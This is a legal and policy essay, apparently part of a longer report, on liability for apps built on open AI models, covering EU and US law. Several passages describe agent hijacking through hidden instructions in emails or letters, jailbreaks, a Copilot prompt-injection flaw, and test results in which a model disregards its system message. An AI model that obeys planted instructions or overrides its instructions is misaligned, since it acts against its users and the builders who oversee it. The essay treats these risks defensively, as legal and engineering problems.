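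The try-on shop needs an output filter even though its purpose is innocent. If its open model sometimes leaves out the swimsuit, the app produces a realistic nude of an identifiable customer who agreed only to be shown in a swimsuit. One such accident probably wouldn't be "reproducible", but if customers reported it every week, the shop would have to fix it.

### Fines and enforcement so far

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. As Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the lower of the two is the limit for small and medium-sized companies, while the higher applies to everyone else, including "small mid-caps", the category just above them. The effect on the maximum is dramatic:

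| Company | Turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-person builder | €1 million | €70,000 | €70,000 |
| Medium-sized company | €40 million | €2.8 million | €2.8 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €7 million | €35 million |
| Large company | €2 billion | €140 million | €140 million |

The small mid-cap has two and a half times the turnover of the medium-sized company but faces a maximum fine more than twelve times as high. A regulator can impose less than the maximum. An order to withdraw the app could easily cost the three-person builder more than the fine.

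National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office generally supervises a system when the same company, or group of companies, developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. An app built on another organisation's open model therefore usually falls to a national authority. The complaint tool announced in the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* covers only systems within the AI Office's remit. Someone with a complaint about the Portuguese app would probably have to find the right national authority or go to court, which the Commission says individuals can also do.

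The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Until it adopts a final version, builders have no settled official definition of "adequate" safeguards. The best evidence they can prepare is test results and records of why they chose each safeguard and how they handled reports. The ban already applies, so a builder whose app needs a filter is breaking it by waiting for the final guidelines before adding one.

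Britain has new criminal offences that cover nudification tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on them. The word "purported" suggests that selling a tool as a nudifier could be an offence even if it doesn't work well.

On 2 December the Commission also asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, what they do to keep nudify apps from spreading. Shultz and colleagues would go further and require payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. These checks could work better than fines against anonymous operators outside the EU, who can ignore a fine but still need customers to find and pay them.

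A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement. But regulators under pressure to show results may be tempted to start with companies that are much easier to find than the people behind those sites, such as a photo-editing company with a registered office in Portugal.

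## Known defects in borrowed software: Log4j and medical devices

Companies were putting other people's free code into their products long before they could download AI models, and serious defects in some of that code became public. Regulators have therefore had time to work out what a company owes its customers when someone else wrote the faulty part.

The best-known case is Log4j, a free component that records what a Java program is doing. The record often includes text that strangers have typed, such as a search term or a username. In 2013 the team behind Log4j accepted a feature that let recorded text trigger a lookup on another computer. The feature also let anyone who typed the right line into a website make Log4j fetch a program from their own server and run it.

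An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports the software, on 24 November 2021. Someone else made it public before the foundation had released a fix, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. Programmers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages, and nobody had a list of where it was. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, about 16 years of work for one person. The organisations that coped best already knew what was in their software.

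### The FTC's warning and its example, Equifax

In January the FTC (2022), the US consumer protection agency, warned companies that failing to find and patch Log4j might violate the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. It threatened to pursue companies that did not take reasonable steps to protect consumer data from Log4j or "similar known vulnerabilities in the future". The FTC acknowledged that volunteers with few resources often maintain open-source components like Log4j, but it directed its threat at the companies that use the software.

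The warning created no new law, and it was about consumer data. An assistant that leaks customers' emails when it reads hidden instructions has a weakness fairly similar to the Log4j flaw. A case against the builder of a chatbot that recommends starvation diets would need a different argument, because that defect doesn't expose consumer data.

The FTC's example was Equifax, a credit reporting company. On 8 March 2017 a US government team published a warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source toolkit for web applications. Equifax's security team ordered staff to patch every vulnerable system within 48 hours. According to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors, the order never reached the people responsible for one system because the mailing list was out of date, and a scan a week later missed the flaw. Attackers began taking data on 13 May, more than nine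 weeks after the warning, and continued for about 76 days.

The breach affected about 147 million people. Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and up to $700 million, according to the FTC (2019). The minimum is about $4 per person affected. Because Equifax settled, no court decided whether it had broken the law.

The missing patch let the attackers into Equifax's systems, but other failures let them take so much data. The attackers found unencrypted passwords that gave them access to 48 more databases, and a device meant to inspect network traffic couldn't read encrypted traffic because a certificate had expired. The FTC's complaint covered weak internal barriers and poor intrusion detection as well as the patch. The FTC therefore expected Equifax to contain an attack even though a free update could have prevented this one, and a builder whose model has no patch has even more reason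 to limit the damage.

### Rules in the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 turns this broad duty into specific ones. It applies to hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It puts most duties on the "manufacturer", the company that markets the product under its own name, which for an AI app is normally the builder.

The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explain that a downloadable phone app is a product under the Act, while a standalone online service is not. If the gym's coaching app runs on members' phones, the Act covers the app and can also cover the gym's server behind it. The Act doesn't cover the hiring tool or the photo editor if people use them only through a website. Internet-connected talking toys, like the Kumma bear, are on the Act's list of "important" products, which can face stricter checks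 before sale.

| Provision | What the builder must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(5) | Exercise due diligence on third-party components, including free ones | 11 December 2027 |
| Annex I, Part I | Release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities | 11 December 2027 |
| Article 13(6) | Tell a component's maintainer about a vulnerability, remedy it and share any fix | 11 December 2027 |
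| Article 13(8) | Handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if shorter | 11 December 2027 |
| Article 13(21) | Correct, withdraw or recall a product that doesn't meet the requirements | 11 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | Report actively exploited vulnerabilities | 11 September 2026 |

The reporting duty already covers products that were on sale before it began. A builder has to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a defect is being exploited, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

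The Act suggests that due diligence include checking whether a component has a CE mark (the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU rules), whether it gets regular security updates and whether a public database lists vulnerabilities in it. The builder can also run its own security tests. The first three checks are of little use for a downloaded model. The Act covers open-source software only if someone supplies it commercially, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains, so many models won't have the mark. An update history shows whether the developer releases new versions, but these don't change the copy the builder has already downloaded. Databases are much more likely to list bugs in the programs that run models than the tendencies of the models themselves. The builder therefore has to rely mainly on testing, including tests that others have published.

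A builder has to secure the whole product, so it would gain little even if a court agreed that weights aren't a software component. The builder could base that argument on the Act's definition of software as computer code, since weights are numbers.

### Does a jailbreak count as a vulnerability?

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness "that can be exploited by a cyber threat", and an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical operating conditions. Neither definition requires a faulty line of code or an available patch.

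Agent hijacking fits the definition well, because an outsider exploits the weakness to make the product act against its user. Jailbreaks are harder to classify. If a customer jailbreaks a retailer's chatbot and gets someone else's address, that is plainly a security failure. If the customer gets advice on committing fraud, the retailer's data and systems are unharmed and the victim is a third party. False statements and bias generally fall outside the definition, because they can do harm without an attacker.

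Recital 51 of the Act supports this distinction. Under that recital, the cybersecurity assessment of a high-risk AI system should consider attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter the system's behaviour, including through data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A stranger who hides instructions in an email is clearly a third party, but a user who types a jailbreak may not be.

Published tests have hijacked closed models as well as open ones. Even if hijacking counts, a ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities may not keep almost every AI agent off the market. According to the Commission's FAQs, whether a flaw is exploitable depends on the product, including what access an attacker needs and whether "compensating controls" already limit the danger. In one example, a router contains a library with a serious flaw but never calls the affected functions, so the manufacturer may be able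 to document the flaw and remove the library in the next regular release.

By the same reasoning, a model's hijacking gap may not be exploitable in an app that reads nothing written by strangers, or in the retailer's bot if its permissions are tight enough. An email assistant built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 that can send messages unsupervised would be much harder to defend. Commission staff wrote the FAQs, which aren't binding, and applying them to language models is an inference.

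iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard linked to the AI Act, may eventually give a firmer answer. It covers model flaws and describes criteria for deciding whether a "technical or organizational solution" adequately deals with a vulnerability. If the test is whether the solution works, filters and restricted permissions could qualify as well as retraining.

The Act doesn't require a patch for every vulnerability found after release, either. Depending on the risk, the FAQs allow a workaround or advice on switching off the affected feature. According to Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), the Commission's July guidance lets a manufacturer weigh the danger of a flaw against a genuine reason for a short delay before release, but cost or commercial strategy alone is not enough. The EU's cybersecurity agency recommends recording each decision with its reasons, an owner and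 a review date. For example, a builder could record that it accepts its model's hijacking rate because the bot can't change delivery addresses, and that it will reconsider if anyone adds that function.

Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* explains that a manufacturer must report a component flaw only if someone has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The exploitation must be malicious, so a published laboratory test doesn't start the 24-hour clock. The manufacturer still has to deal with the flaw and tell the component's maintainer. If attackers hijack a rival's assistant built on the same model, the gym has no incident to report but should check its own app.

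Replacing a weak model may also be easier under the Act than it would be for the hiring tool under the AI Act. A security update that reduces risk without changing the product's purpose usually isn't a "substantial modification", so it doesn't require a new conformity assessment. This helps a builder switch to a model that is harder to hijack, provided the new model doesn't bring different risks.

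### A note-taker for doctors

Makers of medical devices have long had to review the known faults of software they didn't write. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, uses the term SOUP ("software of unknown provenance"). SOUP includes generally available software that wasn't developed for medical devices, which describes most open language models.

Suppose a company sells a tool that transcribes a doctor's conversation with a patient and uses gpt-oss-120b to draft the clinical note. Whether this is a medical device depends on the country and what the tool does. NHS England said in its 2025 guidance that summarising with generative AI probably makes such tools medical devices. In the United States, a tool that only records and files notes may not be one, while a tool that recommends treatment may be. In the EU, the classification also determines which rules apply,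 because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical device regulation.

If the tool is a medical device, the company can follow IEC 62304. Under that standard, the company records the exact version of the model, specifies what the device needs the model to do, and works out how a failure could contribute to harm. If failure could be dangerous, the company must at least review any list of known faults the supplier has published for that version and assess whether each fault could start a chain of events that ends in harm.

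The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach in its 2023 guidance on off-the-shelf software. It asks device makers to describe the component, assess its risks, test it and keep track of its known bugs. OpenAI publishes a model card for gpt-oss instead of a bug list, but the company can go through the card's findings in the same way:

| Known weakness | How it could harm a patient | What the company could do |
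|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from memory (78% on hard factual questions) | The note includes an allergy or dose nobody mentioned | Link each statement to the transcript and check drugs and doses with ordinary code |
| Failure to obey the system message (22% of one test) | The model adds a diagnosis despite an instruction not to | Give diagnoses a separate field that only the doctor can fill in |
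| Hijacking, a risk in agents generally | A referral letter contains instructions that alter the note | Keep letters out of the model's input and give it no power to change records |
| Unsafe replies in long conversations | Unlikely, if nobody can chat with the model | Record the reasoning and reconsider if a chat function is added |

The developer's list is only a starting point. A company that read OpenAI's card but ignored a government test of the same model would struggle to justify that, especially since device makers must also keep monitoring for new safety information after launch.

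IEC 62304 requires a manufacturer choosing a software safety class to assume that the software will fail, because nobody can reliably predict how often a bug will cause trouble. A low error rate on a benchmark therefore doesn't justify a lower class. The manufacturer has to consider how serious the harm would be and what outside the software would prevent it.

Wrong doses can enter patients' records even when doctors review the notes. Suppose the tool drafts 20,000 notes a month and 200 of them (1%) contain a wrong dose. Code that compares doses with the transcript catches 80% of these, leaving 40. If doctors catch 70% of those, 12 wrong doses a month still enter patients' records. If doctors read less carefully because the notes are usually right, and catch only 30%, 28 do. The code also can't catch a dose that the speech recognition transcribed incorrectly, because the transcript contains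 the same error.

The company could avoid much of this risk by leaving doses out of the model's notes and having the doctor enter them. For components whose failure could cause serious harm, the FDA's guidance also recommends assurance about how the developer built the component, including through an audit. If an audit is impossible and a serious risk remains after other precautions, the component may be unsuitable for the device. A small company that downloaded gpt-oss is unlikely to get an audit of OpenAI, so it would have to reduce the risk enough by other means or leave the model out.

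### Why a model can't be patched like Log4j

The basic fault in both Log4j and agent hijacking is that software treats a stranger's text as an instruction. Log4j's maintainers could remove the feature responsible, because a logger can record text without following instructions in it. But a language model is useful largely because it follows instructions in text, and developers have no reliable way to make it follow only the right ones. Training or switching to a newer model can make hidden instructions succeed less often.

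The Log4j flaw also has an identifier, CVE-2021-44228, which a company can look up in a database or give to a scanner. Test reports usually list a model's safety gap under the original model's name, which may not help someone who downloaded a renamed derivative. The difference is smaller for finished applications. In 2025 a hijacking flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, received an ordinary CVE number. Microsoft could close the route through which Copilot leaked data, even if the underlying model remained vulnerable to hidden instructions.

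Repairs are also harder to check in a model than in ordinary software. A company can usually confirm that it has installed the fixed version of Log4j, although scans can miss things, as Equifax's did. A builder has to test its model again, and a good result covers only attacks like the ones in the test. GLM-5.2, for instance, withstood every public hijacking attack CAISI tried but not all of the newly devised ones.

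These differences make it unreasonable to demand that a builder eliminate every documented gap, but they don't excuse leaving the model exposed. In its warning, the FTC referred to "reasonable steps to mitigate", which can include restricting what a model reads, preventing it from sending messages or keeping it out of a task altogether. If none of these makes the risk acceptable, withdrawing the product is the equivalent of installing a patch. A builder that leaves a dangerous product on sale could also face compensation claims.

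Old copies of models are likely to be a problem too. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer, even though anyone could download a fixed version. A builder with several apps should record which model version each one runs, where the copy came from and who is responsible for replacing it. Equifax had a patch and an order to install it, but its mailing list left out the people who had to install it.

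## EU product liability for an app with an open model inside

If a defective app injures someone in the EU, that person will soon be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. But an update that substantially modifies an app makes it a new product, so a builder that swaps in a very different model next year could bring an old app under the new rules.

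The 1985 directive also imposed strict liability, but lawyers disputed whether it covered software. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), who is about to release a first app in Austria, expects the new rules to matter more to small software companies than the AI Act does. That is probably right for a product like the retailer's support chatbot, which the AI Act barely regulates.

### Two manufacturers, one injury

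The Directive's definition of a product includes software. Under recital 13, it makes no difference whether people download the software or use it online, so a web app counts. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, leaves out standalone online services. The recital treats software developers as manufacturers and expressly includes providers of AI systems. A company that puts its own name on someone else's product is also a manufacturer, so if the gym chain buys a ready-made coaching app and adds its logo, it can be liable for what the app does.

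Makers of components can also be liable. A component is any item, "tangible or intangible", that a manufacturer builds into a product, which seems broad enough to include an AI model. If a defective model makes an app defective, the injured person can claim from the builder, the model developer or both. The builder is liable even if it proves that the fault was in the model, because Article 8 makes it responsible for the components it chose to include.

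A hosting company might also be a component manufacturer, since the definition covers digital services that a product needs in order to work. That would matter most if the host itself caused the defect, for instance by compressing the model too heavily.

### Which countries have it in force

Member states have to turn the Directive into national law by 9 December, and an injured person generally can't rely on a directive alone to sue a private company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only three of the 27 had finished:

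| Progress at the time of the survey | Countries |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

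Germany has since joined the first group. According to Januschewsky, its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria has published a draft, but the consultation ended only on 12 November and no government bill had reached parliament by 4 December. Some of the other countries may have finished since the survey.

If a country misses the deadline, its judges must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows. They may not be able to extend it to software if it plainly covers only physical goods.

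### Is a free release of weights commercial?

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds that software into a commercial product, recital 15 makes the manufacturer liable for the software's defects. The original developer is not liable, because it never placed the software on the market. A case like Chai's would fit this rule well, because EleutherAI gave GPT-J away and Chai built a business on it.

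It is harder to say whether a company such as OpenAI or Alibaba acts outside a commercial activity when it gives weights away. The company can point to recital 14, under which putting software in an open repository doesn't normally count as making it available on the market. The recital's examples of commercial supply are software exchanged for money or for personal data, unless the developer uses the data only for purposes such as security. Users provide neither money nor personal data when they download a free model anonymously.

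But the rule on repositories has an exception for uploads made "in the course of a commercial activity", and under recital 26 free supply can still have a business character, for example when products are handed out in a sponsoring campaign. Free weights that advertise a company's paid API or draw customers to its cloud look quite similar. Januschewsky also thinks, with some hesitation, that if a company offered a free tool on its website, the business context would outweigh the lack of a price.

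The software must be free and open-source, meaning that its source code is openly shared and people can freely use, change and redistribute it. Llama 4's licence probably rules it out, as it does under the AI Act. Even for a model under the MIT or Apache licence, a court would have to decide what counts as the "source code" when nobody outside the company has seen the training data.

No court has ruled on any of this. My guess is that a company that sells access to the same model will probably struggle to call its free release non-commercial, while a university group should be able to. The injured person can usually ignore whether the release was commercial, because the builder is liable either way. It matters if the builder is bankrupt or wants the developer to share the cost of compensation.

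### A weekly capsule, taken daily

In an invented case from 2027, a woman in Munich pays €12 a month for a health-coaching app. The German builder runs it on an open-weight model from a large American developer and has added no check on doses. She asks about her high-strength vitamin D, a once-a-week capsule, and the app tells her to take one every day. Ten weeks later she is in hospital with kidney damage, and she goes on to develop an anxiety disorder. Before the app's launch, researchers had published a test in which the model confused daily and weekly doses in 3% of its answers about medicines. (The test is invented too.)

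Under the Directive, unlike in a negligence claim, she doesn't have to show that the builder should have known about these errors. The test still helps her, but mainly as evidence of a defect and as an answer to one of the builder's defences.

She first has to prove damage. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so her anxiety disorder counts if a doctor certifies it, but ordinary distress at having been misled does not. She can claim her lost earnings and medical costs, and her health insurer can claim back anything it paid the hospital. Whether she gets anything for pain and suffering depends on national law. She would have the same rights if someone else had paid for the app, and so would the gym member's teenage son.

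Many other harms from AI apps fall outside the Directive, although other laws may cover them:

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Kidney damage from a wrong dose | Yes |
| Diagnosed depression caused by a defective companion app | Yes |
| Family photos that a hijacked assistant deletes | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| A customer's address that a chatbot reveals | Not by itself |
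| A job application that a biased tool rejects | Not by itself |
| A refund that a chatbot promises and the shop refuses | No, the loss is purely financial |

Next she has to prove that the app is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. The court looks at the finished app, so a documented gap in the model doesn't by itself prove a defect. If the builder had checked every dose against a medicines database, the same model could have been part of a safe product.

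The builder will say that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, but knowing that hardly prepares a paying customer for seven times the right dose. This builder also advertised health coaching and must have expected questions about supplements. The argument still has some merit, because the Directive sets no acceptable error rate and people may reasonably expect less from a chatbot than from a pharmacist.

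### Getting hold of the evidence

Her chat history shows what the app told her but not why. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can use Article 9 to order the builder to disclose relevant evidence. She could ask for the model version, the system prompt, the filter settings, the builder's own test results and any emails about the published test. The same right would help a family find out which model a toy runs on.

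The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also make the builder compile new documents and present technical material in a form people can understand. Reed Smith warns companies that many member states don't treat in-house lawyers' messages as privileged, so the judge could see a lawyer's note advising the builder to ignore the test. The builder can also request evidence, such as pharmacy receipts showing how many capsules she bought.

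The Directive then lets the court presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove:

| Condition | What the court presumes | In the vitamin D claim |
|---|---|---|
| The builder fails to disclose evidence as ordered | Defect | Helps her if the builder withholds its test results |
| The app breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Helps her if the app is a medical device and the builder skipped the required checks |
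| The app obviously malfunctions in ordinary use | Defect | Arguable, since the app ran normally but gave a dangerous answer |
| She has established a defect, and her injury is typical of it | Causation | Likely, since too much vitamin D is a known cause of kidney damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Her best fallback |

The second row can include AI Act duties such as keeping logs for high-risk systems. If the law didn't require a log and the builder kept none, it has nothing to disclose and may avoid the presumption in the first row. But it also has no record to contradict her if she leaves out half the conversation.

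The last row matters most for AI. She can't explain why a model with billions of parameters wrote "every day", but under recital 48 she would only have to show that a defect was likely. A published test in which the same model made the same kind of mistake is good evidence of that. If the builder fine-tuned the model, it can reply that the researchers tested a different version, but the court will want to know how the builder's own version performed.

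Finland and Sweden plan to make this last presumption easier to trigger, according to Reed Smith. Courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this, because it generally forbids countries to adopt stricter or more lenient rules than its own.

The builder can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that she had kidney disease before she subscribed, or that she was already taking the capsules daily when she asked.

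### "Nobody could have discovered it"

Article 11 exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. Recital 52 measures that knowledge by the most advanced level accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. The builder can't rely on this defence, even though AI models are new and hard to understand and none of its three employees read the report, because the researchers had already discovered the model's dosing errors and published them.

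The defence would probably fail even if the researchers had published their test a month after launch. The builder has to show that the defect was undiscoverable while it controlled the app, and it keeps control for as long as it can send updates.

It would also have trouble if no test had been published. If the model gets 3% of such questions wrong and the errors are independent, a tester who spends an afternoon asking 100 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

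The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so it does not help the builder to argue that everyone knows models make these mistakes and nobody can fix them. That argument is relevant to what safety the public can expect, but the obvious answer there is that the builder could have prevented the app from dealing with doses at all. Germany keeps the defence for products like this one, while Finland will continue to exclude it.

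Manufacturers can also escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11 largely removes this defense for software under the builder's control, because the defense doesn't cover defects caused by an update or by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

### Warnings, small print and her own mistakes

The app shows a disclaimer below every answer that it is not a doctor. Under Recital 31, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A general disclaimer therefore does very little to limit liability when the app still answers the question about the dose.

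Warnings still count as part of how the builder presents the product, and a specific warning can change what people expect from it. If the app had warned the user that it might confuse daily and weekly doses, and told her that she must follow the packet, she might have checked. But foreseeable use includes predictable inattention and the behaviour of children, so a toymaker can't rely on a leaflet telling three-year-olds not to ask the toy about matches. Having the app refuse to give doses and send the user to a pharmacist is much safer for the builder than any warning, because it changes what the app does.

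Her own carelessness can reduce the award. If the packet was labelled "once a week" in large letters and the court put a quarter of the blame on her, damages of €40,000 would fall to €30,000. The builder would still owe her the same amount if a pharmacist also failed to notice how many capsules she was buying, or if a stranger exploited a weakness in the defective product, as in agent hijacking.

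The app's terms of service limit the builder's liability to a year's fees, or €144. Under Article 15, neither this clause nor national law can cap the builder's liability to her. The disclaimers in the model's licence don't bind her either.

An injured person has three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Their right to compensation normally expires ten years after the app reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

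### Can the builder recover the money?

If the developer is also liable, the claimant can collect the whole €30,000 from either company. She will probably choose the German builder because it is easier to sue. The builder can then ask the developer to contribute, but the developer has several good arguments against contributing.

The model's developer can argue that its free release was outside any commercial activity. If that fails, it can argue that the model wasn't defective, because nobody is entitled to expect safe prescriptions from a general-purpose model when the developer has told builders in the model card to add safeguards. Article 11 also protects a component maker when the defect comes from the design of the finished product. That argument is easy to make against a builder that connected a bare model to a medical question box. If the builder fine-tuned the model, the developer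 can also blame the fine-tuning.

The parties may also dispute how much control the developer kept. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* explains that a model still receiving updates is considered under its developer's control. The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform objects that this ignores how software keeps developing and how differently people use it. Control is fairly clear with a closed model, but doubtful with open weights, because the developer can't update the builder's copy.

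The licence may stop the builder from recovering money from the developer, even if the developer has no other defence. Article 12 upholds an agreement in which a manufacturer gives up its claim against a small company that supplied defective software. It doesn't mention large developers, and it leaves the wider rules on such claims to national law. A German court would therefore have to decide whether the "as is" clause protects this developer. The builder would be wise to buy insurance rather than count on recovering the money.

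### Horseradish and the information objection

The builder's one argument that could defeat the whole claim is that the app gave her information, and that recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, accepted a similar argument in its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), which concerned a health column in an Austrian newspaper. The column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

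The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the printed paper was only its medium. The advice didn't concern the paper's presentation or use, so it wasn't one of the paper's inherent characteristics. The publisher, printer and author were not strictly liable, though the court left open claims based on fault or contract.

The vitamin D case looks similar to KRONE. In both, someone reads a wrong unit of time, follows the advice and gets hurt. If the user had read the same sentence in an e-book, she would have no claim under the Directive, and it may seem arbitrary to give her one because she read it in a chat window. The timing also helps the builder, because lawmakers wrote recital 13 after KRONE and said they wanted the Directive to reflect the court's recent decisions.

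There are good arguments for treating the app differently from the newspaper. The app's software produced the mistake by running, whereas a person made the horseradish mistake and the newspaper only reproduced it. Recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", and its examples of information are media files, e-books and source code, all of which exist before anyone opens them. Giving advice is also the main function of a health-coaching app, so it is much easier to call the quality of that advice an inherent characteristic of the product. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

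MLex suggests another reply to the objection, which is that KRONE concerned a simple product, while an AI model may be a component or a related service. This distinction weakens the court's reasoning about services, because the new Directive covers digital services that a product needs to function. The reply is incomplete, though, because even a component can deliver information.

Distinguishing errors by where they came from would probably work best. If an app correctly displays a leaflet containing a misprint, the mistake is in the information. If a dose calculator multiplies by seven because of a bug, few people would deny that the software is defective, even though the user sees only a number. The vitamin D answer is closer to the calculator, because the model turned a weekly dose into a daily one. But a chatbot that repeats a false claim from its training data is harder to place, and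 the claimant may be unable to find out whether the model introduced the error or repeated it.

The objection is much weaker when the software itself acts. If an assistant deletes someone's photos, the damage occurs without anyone having to read or believe anything. If the coaching app had ordered the capsules and set a daily reminder, though, the builder could still say that she chose to swallow them.

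The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* considers whether the Directive covers AI chatbots at all. Law firms already advise clients to prepare for it. Mason Hayes & Curran's *AI and Digital Health Products* says the rules will affect AI health apps but exclude pure information. I think most readers of the two texts would say a claimant in Munich has the better argument, but only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

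If she loses on this point, she can still sue for negligence or breach of contract. The published test would then matter even more, because she could not rely on the Directive's presumptions. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for trying again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 26 October that EU lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back.

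## US courts and the maker of the finished product

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's product liability directive. Most of its product liability law is state law that judges have developed case by case. Some of the most useful cases for an AI builder are about cars and factory machines.

Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not tested it. Buick had sold the car to a dealer, so it had no contract with MacPherson. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916) wrote for New York's highest court that the lack of a contract didn't matter. A manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people it expects to use its product if that product is likely to endanger life when made carelessly. Buick was "responsible for the finished product" and should have put the wheels through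 "ordinary and simple tests".

Buick had a better excuse than most AI builders will have. According to the dissenting judge, the supplier had already sold Buick 80,000 wheels, and none had turned out to be made of bad wood. That record suggests a defect rate below about 1 in 27,000. A builder whose model has a documented safety gap can't cite a similar record, because someone has already tested the model and published its failures.

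Cardozo limited the duty to dangers that were probable, not just possible, and wrote that the need for caution grows with the danger. A health-coaching app therefore needs much more testing than a chatbot that tracks parcels. He also said that, unlike Buick, an employer that buys a tool for its workers can rely on the toolmaker's skill. An office that buys a finished chatbot for its staff could make a similar argument, but the company that built the chatbot could not.

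MacPherson still had to show carelessness, but by 1964 California had dropped that requirement for defective products. Chester Vandermark's six-week-old Ford swerved off a freeway and hit a light post, injuring him and his sister, apparently because the brakes had come on by themselves. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co*, Traynor (1964) held that a manufacturer "cannot escape liability by tracing the defect to a component part supplied by another".

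Two other parts of the ruling would help someone injured by an AI app. The crash had damaged the car too badly for anyone to tell exactly what was wrong with the brakes, but the court let the Vandermarks prove a defect from circumstantial evidence. A claimant who can't explain why a model gave a dangerous answer has a similar problem. The dealer's contract promised only replacement parts, but the court held that this did not limit the dealer's strict liability for injuries. If a court treats an AI app as a product, its terms of service may not protect the builder either.

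### When the supplier of a part is liable

Cardozo left open whether the maker of a bad wheel could be liable too. Most US courts now answer such questions with the component-parts rule, set out in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. The Restatement is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, and binds only courts that adopt it.

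Under section 5, a supplier is liable in two situations. The first is when the part is itself defective and the defect causes the harm. The second is when the supplier substantially participated in integrating a sound part into the product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

Drowota (2001), in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*, adopted the rule for Tennessee. McArthur Davis lost most of the fingers on one hand in a Komatsu metal press at a microwave-oven factory. The press had an infrared "light curtain" that stopped the line if anyone reached in. But the factory's layout, which another company had drawn to the factory's specifications, put a robot in the path of the beam, so the line could run only with the curtain switched off. A federal trial court had already ruled for Komatsu under the rule before the Tennessee court confirmed that it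 was part of the state's law.

The press is comparable to an open model that refuses dangerous requests until a builder fine-tunes it, because both come with a safeguard that someone else's design disables. The Restatement's reason for not holding the supplier liable also applies, since a supplier trying to avoid liability would have to study every product its customers made, including those it had no role in developing. Komatsu could at least have visited the factory, but the developer of an open model usually doesn't know who is building with it.

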